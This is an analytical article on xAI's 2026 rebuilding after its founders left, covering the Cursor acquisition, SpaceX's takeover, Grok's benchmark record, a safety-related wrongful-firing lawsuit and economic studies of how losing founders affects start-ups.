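Musk started rebuilding xAI while two of the founders, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, were still there. On 12 March 2026, the day Guodong Zhang announced his exit, Musk wrote on X that the company was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up, Bloomberg reported. Kroiss and Nordeen left about two weeks later.

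Musk's verdict was odd, because he had recruited the founders and had rearranged their teams only a month earlier. The Next Web argued that the verdict seemed to vindicate the founders who had left, and that no amount of capital could rebuild a research culture once the people who created it had gone. Musk had a great deal of capital, and he spent the rest of the year trying to rebuild that culture.

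### New people for the founders' jobs

The founders' reputations had drawn applicants to xAI, and the founders had helped decide whom to hire. Pohlen held the final interview for at least one London post. After most of the founders had left, Musk and a colleague went back through old applications, looking for good people whom xAI had turned down. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Musk wrote that many talented people had not received an offer or even an interview, and added "My apologies". It is unclear whether he hired many of them.

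Musk had more obvious success recruiting from the coding company Cursor, where he hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg. Both reported directly to him, and he wanted xAI to catch up in coding by the middle of the year, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. The two took over work that Musk had given to Kroiss in February. Kroiss was still at xAI when news of their hiring came out, but by 25 March he had told people he was leaving.

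Nordeen had handled operations. On 10 April, two weeks after he left, Michael Nicolls became xAI's president. Nicolls came from SpaceX, where he was a vice president of Starlink, so he knew much more about building networks than about training AI models. Anthony Armstrong, the chief financial officer, left in the same reshuffle.

In May Musk said that SpaceX would absorb xAI completely and run Grok and X as its own AI division. The founders had held some authority simply because they had been there from the start. In the new division, SpaceX would decide who had authority, and its managers had already been checking the work of xAI's staff. Tesla had by then absorbed part of Macrohard in much the same way.

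SpaceX's engineers eventually replaced some of xAI's software too. In November Musk said that xAI had replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used programs for training and running models, with its own C and C++ software in parts of its system. He credited Starlink engineers with some of the work, because their software for moving large volumes of data through space suited AI training, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). The work was close to Pohlen's field, since his London team had built large parts of the system that delivers Grok to users. A rewrite like this doesn't automatically make a model faster or more accurate, as the article points out.

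### The purchase of Cursor

On 21 April SpaceX secured the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay it $10 billion for their joint work. On 16 June, four days after its shares began trading, SpaceX chose to buy Cursor. It closed the deal on 14 August, paying in stock.

The price was about twice investors' $29.3 billion valuation of Cursor the previous November. It was also nearly eight times the 2025 market for coding tools, which Quiroz-Gutierrez put at $7.65 billion, with a forecast of $22.2 billion for 2030.

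For that money SpaceX got a coding product that programmers chose to use, which xAI's founders had not managed to build. Even xAI's own staff often wrote code with Anthropic's Claude instead of Grok, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026). Cursor probably also brought useful training data, because its customers regularly accept, reject and correct code written by AI. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, became chief product officer of the combined business, filling part of the gap left by xAI's founders.

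Keeping the founders might have been cheaper than buying Cursor. The Next Web reported that Meta had offered top AI researchers up to $300 million over four years. At that rate, all eleven founders would have cost $3.3 billion, less than 6% of the price of Cursor. But Cursor had a finished product and paying customers. Some of the founders might also have turned down such an offer, since those who left in 2026 were probably already giving up valuable shares.

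The purchase also led OpenAI to announce in August that it would stop providing its models to Cursor, because in its experience Musk's companies violated contracts. In court that April, Musk had said that xAI "partly" used distillation to develop Grok, meaning that it trained Grok on answers from OpenAI's models. Losing OpenAI's models matters to Cursor because its customers can choose between models from several companies.

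Some of the new staff left. The Information counted 45 departures from Cursor between April and late August, though more people joined than left. Around 1 December, SpaceX merged Cursor's product into its own coding tool, Grok Build. HeadTopics' *SpaceXのAIコーディング製品統合、Grok BuildとしてCursorを再編* reports that models from other companies work in it as before.

### Renting computers to competitors

In July 2024 Pohlen wrote that xAI had an advantage in data, talent and computing power. By April 2026 the founding talent had left, but xAI still had the computing power. Colossus, its cluster of data centres in Memphis, had more than 200,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web. The company now rents out capacity that it might have needed for its own models. Its customers include competing AI developers such as Anthropic and Reflection AI.

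Grok Bot, the office agent that went on sale in August, shows why renting is attractive. Its daily users rose from under 100,000 in early September to over 600,000 by late October, and Musk told investors that he had never seen a product grow so fast. On 1 November, after customers complained of reaching their weekly limits early, he wrote that the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue". Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) explains that an agent uses far more computing than a chatbot because each task can involve many calls to the model, but customers pay a flat monthly fee.

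Grok Bot has about 800,000 paying weekly users, according to company figures. If all of them paid the top price of $200 a month, it would bring in $1.92 billion a year. SpaceX's AI segment spent $12.73 billion on capital investment in 2025. A tenant like Anthropic pays for the chips whether or not xAI profits from its own agents.

### Grok's recovery and relapse

The best independent record of Grok's progress comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. Grok 4.3, the first new model after the last founders left, scored 38 on the index. In its April review, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model was much better at office tasks than its predecessor. Later models did much better, at least until the autumn.

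| Date of result | Model | Score | Models ahead of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Grok 4.5 | 54 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 | 61 | Anthropic's Opus 5 (63) and Fable 5 (62) |
| September, revised index | Grok 4.7 | 46 | Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta |
| Mid-November, revised index | Grok 4.6 | 31 | Most models of similar price; Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led with 65 |

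Grok 4.5 was the first model that xAI trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026). In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model scored about the same on an index for coding agents as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, and just below Fable 5 in Claude Code, at a much lower cost. xAI very nearly met Musk's promise to catch up in coding by the middle of the year.

Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later and was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It cost $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $6 per million written, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 5. It also finished long office tasks in about half as many steps, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Musk said Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models".

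In the same week, Musk seems to have told Cursor's staff almost the opposite. At his first meeting with all of them, on or around 15 August, he reportedly said that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their markets but xAI had "fallen behind", and that he wasn't used to losing. Pearl took this from a report in The Information, which relied on five anonymous insiders. Musk had a reason to exaggerate, because he was telling the staff of a company he had just bought how badly he needed them. But the two statements don't really conflict, because Grok 4.6 was doing well in tests that week while Claude and Codex still had the customers.

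Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, over a week late, and did not outperform all current models. TecnoAndroid's *Grok 4.7 debutta* (2026) reported that it scored 46 on the index, two points more than Grok 4.6 on the same revised tests. xAI's own results were better but mixed. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compared the model with Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 on seven tests, and it came first in two, electrical engineering and legal work. The comparison left out GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model on the index at the time.

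The new model also wrote more, at about 81,000 tokens per task compared with 36,000 for Grok 4.6 and 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. TecnoAndroid warned that it might therefore cost more in practice than its low price suggests. Its output costs $0.49 per task, more than twice Grok 4.6's $0.22. But that is still less than GPT-6 Astra, whose output costs $1.35 per task at $50 per million tokens.

Grok 4.6's score fell from 61 in August to 31 in November because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, not because the model got worse. The new tests were evidently much longer, since running the same model at the same token prices cost $0.84 per task in August and $4.68 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*. The gap between Grok and the leader is more informative. It was two points in August and 34 in mid-November, when PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber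 Model* reported a score of 65 for Fable 5.2. Grok had clearly fallen further behind, although part of the increase comes from harder tests, which spread the models further apart, and Grok 4.7 was probably a few points closer to the leader.

Ordinary users reached a similar judgement. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, no Grok model was among the top ten overall in the last full week of November. In the ranking for building web pages, Grok 4.7 was 29th with 1,639 points and Fable 5.2 was first with 1,822, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Arena uses the Elo system from chess, in which a model that trails by d points should win a share of

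1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

of its comparisons. With a gap of 183 points, people would prefer Grok's page to Fable's about 26% of the time.

On 10 November, Musk publicly admitted that the next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He expected a later model, Grok 5, to beat Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* reports that in November 2025 he had promised Grok 5 for the first quarter of 2026 and said it would be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin. If his new forecast holds, Grok 5 will be about a year late. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the day before he made that forecast.

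It is unclear how much the founders contributed to this record. Kroiss led pretraining until late March, and a large model takes months to train, so he may have worked on Grok 4.5 and 4.6. Grok 4.7 used a new, larger base model, which xAI more likely trained after he left, and it was the weakest of the three relative to its rivals. But this is only one model, and the rivals were improving quickly in the same months.

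### The lawsuit over safety

Jimmy Ba led both research and safety until February. Former employees blamed Musk for neglecting safety, but Devin Kim, an engineer who joined in 2024 and soon rose to a leading position, blames Ba.

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading. He claims that his supervisor, Ba, ignored Musk's instructions for proper safety testing and rejected Kim's proposals for safeguards on Grok. According to the suit, Ba abruptly fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. Kim accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge and seeks unspecified damages. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal published as *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

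These are one side's allegations. If true, they make it less likely that Ba left xAI because Musk cared too little about safety. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, advised xAI on safety when it was founded.

The company calls the safeguards in Grok 4.7 its "best-calibrated" to date.

### Whether losing founders harms a company

Economists have trouble measuring what a founder is worth because founders don't leave at random. Some go because their company is failing, and others because it has made them rich. Comparing companies that kept their founders with companies that lost them would therefore confuse the effects of a founder's departure with its causes.

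Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, avoided this problem by studying founders who died, since a death usually has nothing to do with how the business is doing. In an early version, they matched each of 341 firms whose founder had died with a similar firm that had started in the same year and whose founder was still alive, then compared how the two changed.

Suppose both firms in a pair sell £10 million a year. One founder dies, and a few years later her firm sells £6 million and the other £15 million. Her firm's sales have fallen by 40%, but they are 60% lower than they would probably have been if she had lived. Becker and Hvide found that a founder's death reduced sales by about 60% on average, and employment by 17%. The early results covered up to four years after the death, and the damage lasted, according to University of Warwick's *Entrepreneurs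 really do matter as study shows 60% sales drop*.

The published version covers nearly 1,500 deaths. Small start-ups suffered mainly because more of them closed. Larger ones grew less, and their sales were again about 60% lower. Becker and Hvide attribute the effect to something special about the founders rather than the disruption of changing leaders. In an earlier draft, *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), the effects appeared stronger in industries with highly educated workers and heavy research spending, which would include AI.

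Their work concerns the entrepreneur at the head of a firm, but losing other members of the founding team can hurt too. American start-ups that lost a founding team member to an early death were smaller, less productive and less likely to survive. The damage lasted at least ten years, and hiring replacements did not repair it.

Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, reached a much more positive conclusion about American venture-backed start-ups. At first their data also seemed to show that replacing a founder hurt a company, because start-ups that did it were less likely to reach a profitable sale or a public offering. But investors may replace founders precisely when a start-up is in trouble, as Ewens and Marx explained in a 2017 summary with the same title.

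So they looked for something that affected how many founders were replaced but was unrelated to how well a particular start-up was doing. They used non-compete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a competitor for a time. Between 1995 and 2016, 14 states changed how strictly they enforced these agreements. Where enforcement is strict, fewer outside executives are free to take over a start-up, so investors who want to replace a founder may find nobody suitable.

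In an invented example, a stricter law cuts the share of start-ups that replace a founder from 20% to 15%, and the share that succeed from 30% to 29%. If the law affects success only by preventing replacements, dividing the 1-point drop in success by the 5-point drop in replacements shows that each replacement raises a start-up's chance of success by 20 percentage points. In their actual estimate, Ewens and Marx also found that replacing founders improved performance.

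The word "only" is the weak point. A stricter law also makes it harder for start-ups to hire engineers and easier to keep the ones they have, which could change their chances whoever is in charge.

The two results can both be true. A founder's death is an unplanned loss of someone the firm wanted to keep, while investors usually replace a founder because they think they have found someone better. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) found that, among 4,172 Danish start-ups, those that replaced a founding chief executive were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster.

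xAI fits neither study well, mainly because Musk stayed. He was the founder who controlled the company, raised its money and set its direction, so Becker and Hvide's result is better evidence of what xAI would lose without him than of what it lost with the other eleven. The American evidence on founding teams is closer, but it concerns firms that lost one member, and xAI lost eight in three months.

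In Ewens and Marx's study, the benefit of replacing a founder comes from investors finding someone better for the job. Musk brought in new people, but most of the founders seem to have resigned, and he had not lined up successors for all of them. He could also borrow managers from SpaceX and Tesla, so he did not depend on the supply of outside executives that the study's method relies on.

Money makes the comparison even harder. An ordinary start-up that loses its researchers cannot buy a $60 billion company five months later. If Grok rose in the summer because of Cursor and SpaceX's spending, that shows how much a rich owner can do to make up for lost founders, but it doesn't show that losing them was harmless. Grok's slide in the autumn isn't clear evidence of harm either, because Grok had already trailed its main competitors while most of the founders were still working on it.
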